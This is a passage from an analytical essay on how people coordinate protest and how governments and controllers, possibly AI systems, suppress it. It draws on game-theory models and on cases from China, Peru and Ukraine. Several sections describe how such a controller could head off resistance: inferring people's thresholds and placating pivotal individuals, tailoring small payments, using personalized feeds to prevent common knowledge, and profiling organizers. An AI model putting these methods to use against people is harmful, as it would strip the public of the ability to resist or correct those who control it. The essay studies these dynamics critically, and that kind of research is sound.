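Many large American landlords used software from RealPage to help set rents, but few of their tenants had heard of the company. In October 2022, the news outlet ProPublica reported that the software might be pushing rents up across whole cities. Tenants of different landlords now had a common opponent. They filed lawsuits, San Francisco banned such software in 2024, and the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage that August. Journalists could identify a common opponent because so many landlords had bought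 from one company. If the landlords had used a dozen interchangeable systems that all pushed rents up in the same way, journalists would have had no single company to name.

### When people blame the wrong target

People who blame the wrong organization can still protest, but they may change very little. In December 2013, housing campaigners in San Francisco began blocking the private buses that took employees of Google and other technology companies to work. The buses were conspicuous and used public bus stops, so they made a good symbol of what the technology boom was doing to the city. The city responded by charging the companies to use the stops. Rents kept rising because the buses had not caused the increase.

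Protests against AI could produce similar victories. A company might dismiss an executive, or a city might cancel a contract with a notorious supplier, and another system would make the same decisions under a different name. This is a particular danger in drift, where withdrawing any one system would restore little human control. In designed control, the controller can choose the scapegoat in advance.

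Nike's critics had more success because they targeted a company that could give orders to the factories. Protesters therefore need to know whether their target has the power to stop the harm, which is often easier to find out than who caused it. A letting agent, for example, can stop using a screening service even if neither the agent nor the applicant understands its scores.

A mistaken or incomplete accusation can also lead people to a better one, because an organization under attack has a reason to say who else was involved. On 2 September 2020 Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, admitted to a parliamentary committee that using the algorithm had been a "fundamental mistake", but he added that Ofqual had originally advised holding socially distanced exams and that the education secretary had decided to cancel them. A company blamed for an AI system it merely resold would have the same reason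 to name others, and the contracts to support its account.

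## How people come to act together

A driver may know that Uber has cut his pay and that other drivers blame Uber too, and still go to work on the day of a strike. If he stays at home and few others do, he loses a day's earnings for nothing. Each driver's decision therefore depends on what he expects the others to do.

A union can get people to act together by naming a date. But employers can dismiss organizers and governments can arrest them, and a capable AI system might identify organizers before they had any followers. People may then have to coordinate without a leader.

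### Meeting without a plan

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) contains puzzles for people who want to make the same choice but cannot talk to each other. In one, you have to meet a stranger in New York City, and neither of you knows where the other will go. Schelling tried the puzzles on an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, where trains from New Haven arrive. When he asked them to choose a time as well, nearly all chose noon.

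People also coordinated well on more abstract choices. When asked to name the same side of a coin as their partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked to write the same positive number as everyone else, two-fifths wrote 1. People who aren't trying to match anyone often pick 3, 7 or 13, but 1 is easier to agree on because it is the only smallest positive number, whereas there are many favourites.

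The best meeting place is a unique one. Schelling gave some people a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one. Similarly, a harm that takes many different forms may fail to bring people together because no single form stands out.

In another version of the map puzzle, one person knew both positions and the other knew only her own. Most of those who knew only their own position stayed put, and almost all of their partners walked the whole way to them. Similarly, people who have lost different amounts may unite behind a demand that suits some of them much better than others if it is the only one they have all heard of.

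Schelling applied this reasoning to riots. Members of a crowd need to know where to gather and when to act, so that nobody acts alone. If the authorities have removed the leaders, an "incident" can take their place, because everyone who hears of it expects the others to treat it as a signal. An incident such as a stolen election can work even if it makes nobody angrier, as long as it changes what people expect one another to do.

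Historical examples can exaggerate the power of incidents, because people remember those that came before uprisings and forget similar ones that led to nothing. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) identifies a related problem with evidence about revolutionary groups. In its model, a small group uses violence to persuade the public that hostility to the government is widespread. But such groups become active only where people are already prepared to join in, so violence could often precede revolutions without causing them.

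### Why a hated government can look secure

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) collects many cases of people failing to foresee a revolution. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported home, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious." In September 1977 the CIA judged in a study that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, and sixteen months later he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

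The economist Kuran explains these surprises by preference falsification, which means stating in public a view one does not hold in private. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of hiding what they think. Supporting the opposition becomes more rewarding as it grows, so people who dislike the government may switch sides once enough others have. Those who like the government most switch last, if at all. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied the idea to Eastern Europe, where people had hidden their dislike of communist governments, making those governments appear invincible even to others who disliked them.

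The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already described how small differences between people can have large effects on a crowd. Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join in before that person will. Suppose ten couriers have the following thresholds for refusing to work:

| Courier | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
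| Monday | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

On Monday courier A refuses to work and nobody joins him, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. That night B argues with a customer and decides that one other courier is enough. On Tuesday A stops work, so B does too. Two is enough for C, and so on until all ten have stopped. A survey of the couriers would have found almost the same discontent on both days.

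In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran said that large uprisings come as a surprise because nobody knows what would trigger them. A capable system might change that if it could estimate people's thresholds from their messages and behaviour. It could then keep all ten couriers except A at work by placating only B. Secret police and personnel managers have tried something similar, but with much less information.

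This method works badly against a shock that everyone feels. Suppose the company has placated B so thoroughly that he would join only after the other nine. Then a courier dies at work, and everyone becomes willing to act with one fewer companion than before. C now needs only one other person, so she joins A. D needs two and joins next, and so on up the list until even B stops work. To prevent this, the company would have to placate many more couriers or stop them from hearing the news.

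### Knowing what the others know

The couriers in this example can see who has already stopped. If they all must decide at the same time, each needs to know that the others are willing to stop and what the others know. The political scientist Michael Chwe showed that whether people have this knowledge can depend on who talks to whom.

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan will each strike if at least three of them do, counting themselves. Ann and Cat each talk privately to Ben and to Dan, but never to each other. Ann therefore knows that enough people are willing, counting herself, Ben and Dan, but she doesn't know whether Cat is. If Cat had refused to strike on any terms, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ann, and would go to work. Ann can't rule this out, so she can't rely on Ben, or on Dan for the same reason. The other three are in the same position, so nobody strikes.

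Now suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat all talk to one another, while Dan talks only to Cat. There are still four pairs talking. But Ann, Ben and Cat each know that the other two are willing, and that the other two know it as well, so those three go on strike.

Chwe called attention to common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. He thought it helped to explain why advertisers value large television audiences. When a product is more useful if other people have it, a buyer wants to know that other people have seen the advertisement too. Chwe found that companies selling such products tended to advertise on popular programmes and to pay more for each viewer.

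A personalized news feed could therefore make protest harder without censoring anything. A million people might each read about the courier's death without knowing whether anyone else had. But people can restore common knowledge quite easily. Ann, Ben and Cat need only a group chat, and people in a public square can see how many others have come. To prevent this, a controller would have to interfere with ordinary conversation as well as the news.

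### The regime-change model

Myerson (2009) remarks that Schelling taught through carefully chosen examples instead of general mathematical theories. Economists later built a model that lets us ask when people need a focal point. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out a standard version, which applies to bank runs and currency attacks as well as revolutions. Here the "regime" could be a pay system and an "attack" a strike against it.

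The basic version has four ingredients:

- *Strength.* The regime has a strength θ, and it falls if the share of people who attack is at least θ. A regime with θ = 0.4 falls if 40 per cent of people attack it.
- *Payoffs.* Attacking costs *c*, which lies between 0 and 1, and taking part in a successful attack pays 1. An attacker therefore ends up with 1 − *c* after a success and −*c* after a failure. Anyone who stays at home gets 0.
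- *Private signals.* Nobody knows θ. Each person has a private signal *x*, which equals θ plus a random error. Its precision is β, meaning one divided by the variance of the error. With β = 4, a typical error is 0.5.
- *A public signal.* Everyone sees the same signal *z*, with precision α. Angeletos and colleagues express this as a belief that everyone starts with, but the mathematics is the same.

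If people knew θ exactly, and it lay between 0 and 1, either everyone might attack because they expected everyone else to, or everyone might stay at home because they expected the others to stay at home. One of Schelling's incidents could determine which happened.

When people are uncertain, each attacks if the regime looks weak enough to her. Call the highest private signal at which she will attack *x\**, and the strongest regime that falls as a result θ*. These two numbers have to satisfy two conditions. For a regime of strength θ*, the share of people whose signals fall below *x\** must be exactly θ*:

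θ* = Φ(√β × (x* − θ*))

Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. The other condition concerns a person whose own signal is exactly *x\**. She must be indifferent between attacking and staying at home, so she must put the probability of success at exactly *c*:

Φ(√(α + β) × [θ* − (βx* + αz) ÷ (α + β)]) = c

The fraction inside the square brackets is her best estimate of the regime's strength, an average of the two signals that gives more weight to the more precise one. Solving the first equation for *x\** and putting the answer into the second gives:

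Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (α ÷ √β) × (θ* − z) = √(1 + α ÷ β) × Φ⁻¹(1 − c)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The right-hand side is constant, and the left-hand side goes from minus infinity to plus infinity as θ* goes from 0 to 1, so the two sides must be equal for at least one value of θ*. If the left-hand side rises throughout, they are equal for only one value, and the model has a single outcome.

The slope of the left-hand side is the slope of Φ⁻¹ minus α/√β. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is smallest at θ* = 0.5, where it equals √(2π), or about 2.51. There is therefore a single outcome, whatever *z* and *c* may be, when

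α ÷ √β ≤ √(2π)

When β = 4, √β is 2. If α = 1, the ratio of α to √β is 0.5, well below the limit, and there is one outcome. If α = 10, the ratio is 5 and there may be several outcomes.

Suppose attacking costs 0.5 and the public signal puts the regime's strength at 0.5. With α = 1, regimes weaker than 0.5 fall and stronger ones survive. With α = 10, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. The middle one is unstable, because a slight change in expectations would push people towards one of the others. People might therefore attack only regimes that look almost powerless, or all regimes except those that look almost invincible. If some event led people to expect an attack, a regime of strength 0.6 that had stood for years could fall without anyone learning anything new about it.

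In the same example with α = 10, more than one outcome is possible only if the public signal lies between about 0.36 and 0.64. Below that range, people all know that the regime looks weak and they attack, while above it they stay at home. A focal event therefore matters most when public information is precise but the contest looks close.

### Revolt without a focal point

In the model, people can still bring down a regime if a controller eliminates all public signals, contrary to what the argument from the four features would lead us to expect. Without public signals, α is zero and the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − *c*, so regimes weaker than 1 − *c* fall even though people have no information in common. Angeletos and colleagues show that the result is nearly the same when there is some public information but the private signals are very precise.

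Someone whose signal is exactly at the cut-off has no idea whether she is more or less optimistic than other people, so she thinks any turnout from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The attack succeeds if turnout reaches θ*, which has a probability of 1 − θ*. She is indifferent when that probability equals her cost *c*, so θ* is 1 − *c*.

Suppose *c* is 0.3 and a pay system has a strength of 0.6, meaning it would collapse if 60 per cent of workers went on strike. The workers have precise private signals, so almost all of them judge its strength to be close to 0.6. That is below the cut-off, which is close to 0.7, so they strike. They have no anniversary or leader's announcement to set the date, although the model has everyone decide at the same moment.

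People in the model reach their decisions by a chain of reasoning. Someone who thinks the regime is about to collapse by itself will attack regardless of what others do. Someone slightly less hopeful expects a few such people to attack, which makes success likely enough for her to join them. The next person takes her into account, and so on up to the cut-off. A similar chain runs down to the cut-off from people who think the regime could survive even if everyone attacked.

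A controller who eliminates focal points by removing common knowledge makes strong systems safer but weak ones more vulnerable. If it were common knowledge that a system's strength was 0.8, the workers could bring it down by striking together, but with only private signals they would not try. A system of strength 0.6 might survive if its strength were common knowledge, because the workers might all expect one another to stay at work, but it falls when they have only precise private signals.

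Real people are unlikely to reason through all these steps, but they may behave as if they had. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels had people play a game of this kind for money. Most players acted on cut-offs, and they were only slightly more willing to risk acting together when information was public than when it was private. But the players knew the rules and the stakes, whereas a worker may not know how many strikers it would take to make a company give way.

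### After an attack fails

A failed protest shows everyone that the regime was stronger than the protesters had hoped. Angeletos and colleagues extended the model to repeated attacks and found that a failure can produce a long quiet period, which ends only if people learn more.

Suppose *c* is 0.5, both signals have a precision of 1, and the public signal puts the regime's strength at 1, so people start out thinking it is strong. In the first attack, only regimes weaker than about 0.22 fall. A regime of strength 0.4 survives, and everybody now knows that its strength is more than 0.22. If they learn nothing else, another attack is not worth the risk. But if their private signals become more precise over time, a second attack could bring down regimes with strengths up to nearly 0.5, including this one.

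An attack could follow, but it might not, because people could also go on expecting none. In the model, a regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls but not when. A controller who has defeated one protest therefore cannot assume that people have accepted its control because they are quiet afterwards. Public news or the slow accumulation of private experience can lead them to protest again.

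### Raising the cost of protest

Raising the cost of protest, *c*, helps a controller because attacks bring down only regimes whose strength is below 1 − *c*. If *c* rises from 0.3 to 0.8, that threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

Threats, the obvious method, work badly for a controller who wants to go unnoticed, because a penalty deters people only if they expect it. A driver who fears losing future jobs for joining a strike may stay at work, but he has no reason to fear this beforehand if the company reduces his jobs secretly. People who expect a penalty also have a further grievance and a better idea of who is controlling them.

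A small concession can raise *c* more discreetly, because *c* is the cost of protest divided by what people stand to gain. Suppose a strike costs each worker £30 and victory would be worth £100, so *c* is 0.3. If the company gives back £50 beforehand, victory is worth only another £50, and *c* rises to 0.6. The maximum strength of a system that a strike could bring down then falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Individual payments to dissatisfied couriers could therefore protect a company without frightening anyone. A system with detailed information about each person could calculate the smallest payment that would keep her from striking.

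### Changing what people know

It might seem that a controller would also benefit from blurring people's private signals, for example by making it hard to tell how many customers are leaving or how worried the managers are. In the basic model this depends on what people believe in common. The table shows the strongest regime that would fall if *c* is 0.5 and the public signal has a precision of 1:

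| Precision of private signals | Public signal: strong (1) | Public signal: middling (0.5) | Public signal: weak (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

When private signals are vague, people rely more on the public one. This helps a regime that everyone believes is strong but hurts one that everyone believes is weak. Iachan and Nenov (2014) found another way in which blurring private signals can hurt a regime. In their more general model, the payoffs also vary with the regime's strength. Poorer information makes a regime more likely to fall if the payoff from a successful attack varies more with the regime's strength than the payoff from a failed one does.

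Slanting information may work better than blurring it. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime that uses propaganda to appear stronger than it is. An uprising needs enough participants, so propaganda can prevent one by making each person doubt that it would succeed. Edmond's 2007 draft shows that this can work even on perfectly rational people who know that the regime manipulates information. They cannot fully correct for the manipulation because they don't know how strong the regime really is and each has a different impression of it. In that version, propaganda was effective if people's signals about the regime's strength were precise enough, so a controller that blurred all information would also make its own message less convincing.

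In a 2011 working paper on improvements in information technology, Edmond distinguished between the quantity of information people receive and its reliability, which falls when sources are more willing to serve the regime. A given percentage increase in reliability affected the regime's chances of survival exactly twice as much as the same increase in quantity. If both grew by about the same percentage, the regime would be less likely to survive. AI assistants could greatly increase the quantity, but their effect on protest would depend heavily on whether the people who controlled them could slant their answers.

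### Divide and rule

A controller may not need to hide its strength if the people it harms cannot count on others for support. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) analyses how citizens can force officials to respect their rights. Citizens have to act together, but their interests differ and they often disagree about how government should be limited. A ruler can exploit those differences by violating the rights of some citizens while keeping the support of others.

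A small game shows how this works. A delivery company has two groups of couriers, North and South, and each group earns 10. The company can cut a group's pay by 4. If both groups strike, the company restores all the pay it has cut, but if only one strikes, nothing changes. Striking costs a group 1. The table gives North's earnings and then South's:

| | Neither strikes | Only North strikes | Both strike |
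|---|---|---|---|
| Company cuts both groups' pay | 6, 6 | 5, 6 | 9, 9 |
| Company cuts only North's pay | 6, 10 | 5, 10 | 9, 9 |

When the company cuts everyone's pay, both groups gain from a joint strike. Each needs only some assurance that the other will take part, which a focal point such as a well-chosen date can provide. When the company cuts only North's pay, South would lose 1 by striking and gain nothing immediately, so it keeps working. North would only lose more by striking alone. A focal point would not help here, because the two groups no longer want the same thing.

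South may also consider that if it refuses to help now, North may refuse to help next year, when the company might cut South's pay. Helping costs South 1 and could prevent a loss of 4, so it is worthwhile if South thinks its chance of being next is more than one in four. The company can discourage South from joining the strike by giving it a bonus of 1 for staying at work. Joining would then cost South 2, so it would be worthwhile only if South thought its chance of being next was more than one in two.

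But divide and rule is expensive. The company would save 8 if it could cut both groups' pay without provoking a strike, but it saves only 3 by cutting North's pay and giving South a bonus. A controller who needs to keep many people happy can take much less from the population as a whole.

Personalization could make this cheaper by letting the controller deal with many small groups. Suppose there are twenty groups, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of a pay cut next year. With the same figures as before, helping another group costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.2 a year, so a group would have to look more than five years ahead for helping to be worthwhile.

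Whether people act together also depends on whether they can tell who will be next. If the company chose its victims at random, everyone would share some risk and have some reason to support a common defence. If it used a profile that always picked the same people, those who knew or guessed that they didn't fit the profile could feel safe and ignore the problem. This is a reason to expect personalization to damage solidarity more than random variation does. But if the profile is secret, people who are safe may still worry that they will be next, as many supporters of bans on surveillance pricing did.

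Weingast thought that citizens could overcome their differences by agreeing beforehand on which actions they would treat as violations. A constitution can provide such an agreement. People then defend a rule that protects all of them, no matter who is harmed when it is broken. A union contract that sets a minimum rate of pay does something similar for couriers who earn different amounts.

Such rules can also coordinate the people who carry out orders. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that human rights laws can influence what officials expect of one another when a government tells them to violate rights. An official who refuses alone may lose her job, but she is safer if her colleagues refuse too. For this to work, the law has to be common knowledge among them. A government that replaced those officials with obedient software would no longer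 face this obstacle, even if everyone knew the law.

### What the models leave out

In the regime-change model, people who stay at home gain nothing if the attack succeeds. But in a real dispute, a driver who works through a strike usually gets the same pay rise as the strikers. This gives each driver a reason to let others strike, so the model probably makes protest look too easy. Kuran deals with the problem by assuming that no individual expects to affect the outcome. People in his model join the opposition for the approval and companionship of its supporters, and because they dislike hiding what they believe.

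The regime-change model also assumes that people agree on a target and that attacking it is the right response, though they are uncertain how strong it is. A thousand couriers with different complaints, half of whom blame the restaurants, would not fit this model. Even if their private signals were excellent, they might still not strike.

Most importantly, everyone in these models has a reason to join a successful revolt. Kuran takes private preferences as given, and Angeletos and colleagues assume that everyone who takes part in a successful attack gains from it. A controller who could change what people want would not need to keep them from acting together, because they would see nothing to gain by it.

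## Governments that try to avoid provoking protest

Governments that cannot change what people want can still try to keep them from acting together. Some authoritarian governments have tried to do this without the mass arrests and sweeping bans that would give people a common cause. Their record is the nearest thing to a test of the argument from the four features, although their methods have been much less capable than the AI systems the argument concerns.

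### What Chinese censors deleted

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) examined whether China's censors delete social media posts to silence criticism or to stop people from organizing. They collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, using software that downloaded posts before the censors had read them and checked later which had disappeared. Across 85 topics, they found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. When the event was a protest or seemed likely to lead to one, the share of posts that censors deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. The share was no higher when the event was a government policy or ordinary news.

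Chinese censors removed about 80 per cent of the posts that took a side on three events linked to protest, whether the posts supported or criticised the government. For three policy topics, they removed about 10 per cent. After one of the events, in which a man bombed government buildings in Fuzhou over the demolition of his home, they deleted a post that condemned him and praised the government's compensation payments. They left up a post that called the one-child policy brutal, but they deleted rumours that iodized salt protected people from radiation. The rumours had nothing to do with the government, but they had set off a rush to the shops in Zhejiang province by crowds that it did not control.

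The censors were leaving grievances online and removing posts about events around which people might have gathered. However, the researchers could not see posts that automatic filters had stopped before publication, so they ran an experiment. In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites, randomly assigning the kind of post each account would send. Sites were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to censor posts about current protests and similar events than posts about other news. They treated criticism of the government no more harshly than praise.

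Two-thirds of the sites had software that held some posts back for checking, but it worked badly because it relied largely on keywords, which appear in loyal posts as well as hostile ones. Human censors had to correct its mistakes. When King and colleagues set up their own site, their software supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

The tolerance these studies describe may have been narrower than it looks. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the uncensored criticism in the earlier data was a response to official requests for public comment. Xi Jinping has also restricted speech further since becoming China's leader in late 2012.

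Language models could do much of the filtering that keywords did badly. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples of Chinese text, apparently meant for a system that used a language model to flag sensitive posts. The system's priorities included pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labour disputes, all of which have led to protests. The leak did not reveal who had built the system or how well it worked.

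A government that deleted every complaint would lose useful information. King and colleagues suggest that criticism helps China's leaders learn which policies and local officials are making people angry, so they can respond before the anger spreads. Even if censorship were cheap and accurate, a government would still have this reason to let people complain.

### Obstacles that people barely notice

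Many Chinese sites told readers when censors had removed a post, sometimes with a picture of two cartoon police officers. In her 2018 book *Censored*, Margaret Roberts, who also worked on both studies, distinguished this open censorship, which relies on fear of punishment, from two less noticeable methods. Friction makes information slower or harder to reach, for example by making a foreign site load badly. Flooding buries information under other material. People may put up with both because they look like the ordinary annoyances of the internet.

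Roberts also compared bloggers who had written similar posts, and found that those whose posts the censors removed tended to keep writing about the subject and complained more about censorship. Friction has a different weakness, since anyone determined enough can get past it. It works only while few people are that determined, and the sudden block on Instagram backfired because it gave many people a reason to get around it.

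King, Pan and Roberts described an example of flooding in a 2017 article based on leaked emails from a propaganda office in Jiangxi province. The emails contained nearly 44,000 social media posts, almost all by government employees. The researchers estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year across China. The writers mostly posted cheerful or patriotic messages, often in coordinated bursts when protest seemed possible. They rarely argued with critics, which would have prolonged the dispute.

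Governments can also use chatbots to obstruct people one at a time. In a 2026 PNAS Nexus study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found that Chinese language models refused political questions more often than foreign models and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Users who would notice a refusal may not notice that an answer has left something out.

Several studies suggest that people object less to control they cannot see. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) asked why surveys find so much support for social credit, a group of schemes that reward and punish people for their conduct. They attribute this support partly to ignorance of the repression, which is targeted, hard to see, and further hidden by propaganda and censorship. In their experiment with 750 students, those who learned how the government could use the schemes for repression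 supported them less.

*The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a related survey experiment with more than 500 students. Digital surveillance deterred them from civic activity, as human informers did, but it damaged their trust in one another and in the government less. Students' survey answers are a weak guide to what a whole population would do, and Chen and Zhan (2025) describe the wider evidence as mixed. Older research held that repression breeds resentment, but some recent studies find that citizens may support it.

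### Picking out individuals

Technology helps people organize and helps governments stop them. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) models both effects and concludes that the government may gain more, because it can act before a protest begins. To do that without punishing large numbers of people, it has to know whom to stop. According to a 2014 study by Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon, the secret police in communist Bulgaria replaced mass repression with surveillance and selective arrests as their information improved.

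China has computerized much of this work. Its Golden Shield system links population records to identity checks at stations, hotels and internet cafés. If someone on a police blacklist buys a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerts the local police, who can stop her before she leaves.

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that such systems let governments spend less on keeping everyone content. A government that cannot identify its most determined opponents has to offer benefits to the whole population to keep moderates from joining those opponents. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them instead.

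Xu tested this by comparing changes over time in Chinese counties. Police in about 40 prefectures (groups of counties) had finished the first phase of Golden Shield by 2005, ahead of the others. Public-security spending in their counties then grew by an extra 3.6 to 11.6 per cent, depending on how the analysis allowed for earlier differences. In counties that tested a later phase with street cameras, the police detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, almost doubling the average of 0.13 per county. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the first phase was complete. Slower growth in welfare spending affects far more people than the arrests do, but people find such gradual losses hard to protest against.

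None of this shows whether surveillance reduces protest. Comparing places with and without it would be misleading, because police buy more surveillance equipment where they expect trouble. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to avoid this problem. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They predicted each prefecture's unrest from 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in the country that day. They then checked whether less of the predicted unrest occurred where police had already bought more facial-recognition AI.

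Weather favourable to unrest had less effect where police had more AI. With an average amount of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable weather increased unrest by 0.92 of a standard deviation. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, or a quarter less, though the true reduction could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly a half. The estimated reduction was more than half where police had built up large stocks of both AI and high-resolution cameras. Facial-recognition AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect, so the result probably isn't just due to technologically advanced places being calmer.

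Protests that depend on the weather are probably not very determined, so the study does not show whether cameras would stop people who were furious. It suggests that police can prevent some protests without reducing discontent. After buying the technology, police forces also hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks, leaving fewer officers on the street who might refuse an order.

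Picking out individuals also produces mistakes. Suppose 200 people in a city of a million would organize a protest, and a system flags 90 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 180 organizers and about 10,000 other people. If the police detain them all, they create the mass grievance they wanted to avoid. If they raise the threshold for suspicion, they miss more organizers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that rulers in this position swing abruptly between tightening and loosening control, as China has. The problem is smaller if the controller's response is mild, such as making the news these people see slightly duller, because they will not riot over that.

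### Rulers who prefer spin to terror

China still imprisons dissidents and has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so it is an imperfect example of a government that avoids provoking protest. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman describe better examples in their 2022 book *Spin Dictators*. They divide modern dictators into those who rule mainly by fear and those who pretend to be democrats, manipulate the news and use little open violence. The second kind made up 13 per cent of dictators who took power in the 1970s and 53 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s.

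They argue that a spin dictator survives by persuading most people that he governs well. Educated people with better information know otherwise, so he has to buy their silence or keep their views from spreading. Open brutality would suggest that he had something to hide. The trend doesn't show that spin keeps rulers in power longer, because today's dictators also face richer and better-educated populations, who may be harder to rule by fear.

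Alberto Fujimori of Peru was one such ruler. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, secretly bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept receipts and videotapes. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido (2004) found that Montesinos typically paid a channel owner about a hundred times as much as a politician. But he had not bribed Canal N, a small cable channel, and on 14 September 2000 it broadcast a tape of him handing cash to an opposition congressman. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand, and in November he resigned by fax from Japan. The bribes had gone unnoticed for years, but the tape gave Peruvians a specific event to react to and a person to blame.

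Peruvians had already protested in large numbers that July over an election they believed Fujimori had rigged. Spin dictators need to hold elections to look like democrats, but an election also gives their opponents a known date around which to organize protests. In *Enough!* (2007), the political scientist Joshua Tucker used this to explain the uprisings that removed governments in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005.

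Tucker argued that people ordinarily suffer from a bad government separately. One person has to bribe a policeman and another loses a business to a corrupt tax inspector, and either would take a great risk by protesting alone. When the government steals an election, everyone who voted against it suffers the same wrong at the same time, which gives them a signal to act together, like the incidents Schelling described. They also have something to gain immediately, since overturning the result would remove the government.

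In Ukraine, an exit poll on 21 November 2004 put the opposition candidate about nine points ahead, but the official count showed him losing by about three. Hundreds of thousands of people protested in the centre of Kyiv, the supreme court annulled the vote on 3 December, and the opposition candidate won the rerun. The fraud had all four features, including an error that anybody could see by comparing the exit poll with the official count.

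Tucker chose cases in which protesters won. In Belarus, however, huge crowds protested against the result of the August 2020 election, and President Lukashenko kept power by arresting thousands of protesters. A more careful ruler can control television and disqualify strong rivals months before the vote, so that he doesn't need to falsify the count.

### Red codes in Henan

In April 2022, four rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Hundreds of thousands of people across the country had money in them. Some planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand it back.

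At the time, everyone in China needed a health code, a coloured square on their phone showing their risk of carrying Covid-19. People with a green code could move around, but a red one kept them off trains and out of buildings and could send them into quarantine. In June, depositors arriving in Zhengzhou scanned the code at the station and their health codes turned red, although they were healthy and had not come from places with outbreaks.

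The city had used a public health system to pick out individuals and stop them from gathering without needing to arrest them. But the depositors were already in touch through online groups, where they quickly saw that the red codes were going to people with money in the banks. An official investigation found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 871 were not in Zhengzhou and had scanned a copy of a local code that somebody had sent them.

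The story outraged people who had never heard of the banks, because their own freedom depended on the same app. On 22 June the city announced that it had punished five officials. On 10 July, about a thousand depositors protested outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The next day the authorities promised to repay customers, starting with those who had up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,400) in the banks.

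### The fire in Urumqi

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, by the official count. Parts of the city had been under lockdown for more than 100 days, and many people believed that Covid barriers had trapped the victims or delayed the fire engines. Officials denied this, and one said that some residents' ability to rescue themselves had been too weak.

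People in Urumqi protested the following night. On 26 November a crowd gathered in Shanghai on a street named after Urumqi, so nobody had to announce a meeting place. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, counted 43 protests in 22 cities over three days. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which people understood even though they gave censors no words to search for.

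On 18 September, a bus taking people to quarantine had crashed in Guizhou province, killing 27 of them. The crash caused anger online but no wave of street protests. By late November many more people were living under restrictions (more than 400 million, the bank Nomura estimated), and they could easily imagine themselves in the burning building.

On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid controls, including the use of health codes in most public places. The protests were probably one reason for the timing, but there were others. The government had begun to relax the rules on 11 November, before the fire. The virus was also spreading despite the controls, with a record of about 40,000 new cases a day in late November, and lockdowns were damaging the economy and draining local budgets. China would probably have had to abandon the policy within months anyway. But it did so suddenly,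 in winter, when many of the oldest people had not had a booster, which suggests that officials felt they could no longer wait. China's leaders have not published their deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the pressure on them came from the protests.

Police used phone-location records to find people who had been at the protest, and detained some of them in the following weeks.

The red codes and the Covid controls both had most of the four features:

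| | Red codes, June 2022 | Covid controls, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | Yes: healthy people were marked as infectious | Yes: lockdowns confined the sick and the healthy alike |
| Discrete | Yes: a code changed colour at a known moment | Partly: restrictions dragged on, but the fire had a date |
| Simultaneous | Partly: 1,317 people, at different moments | Yes: hundreds of millions of people |
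| Attributable | Yes: the government ran the codes | Yes: Xi had made the policy his own |

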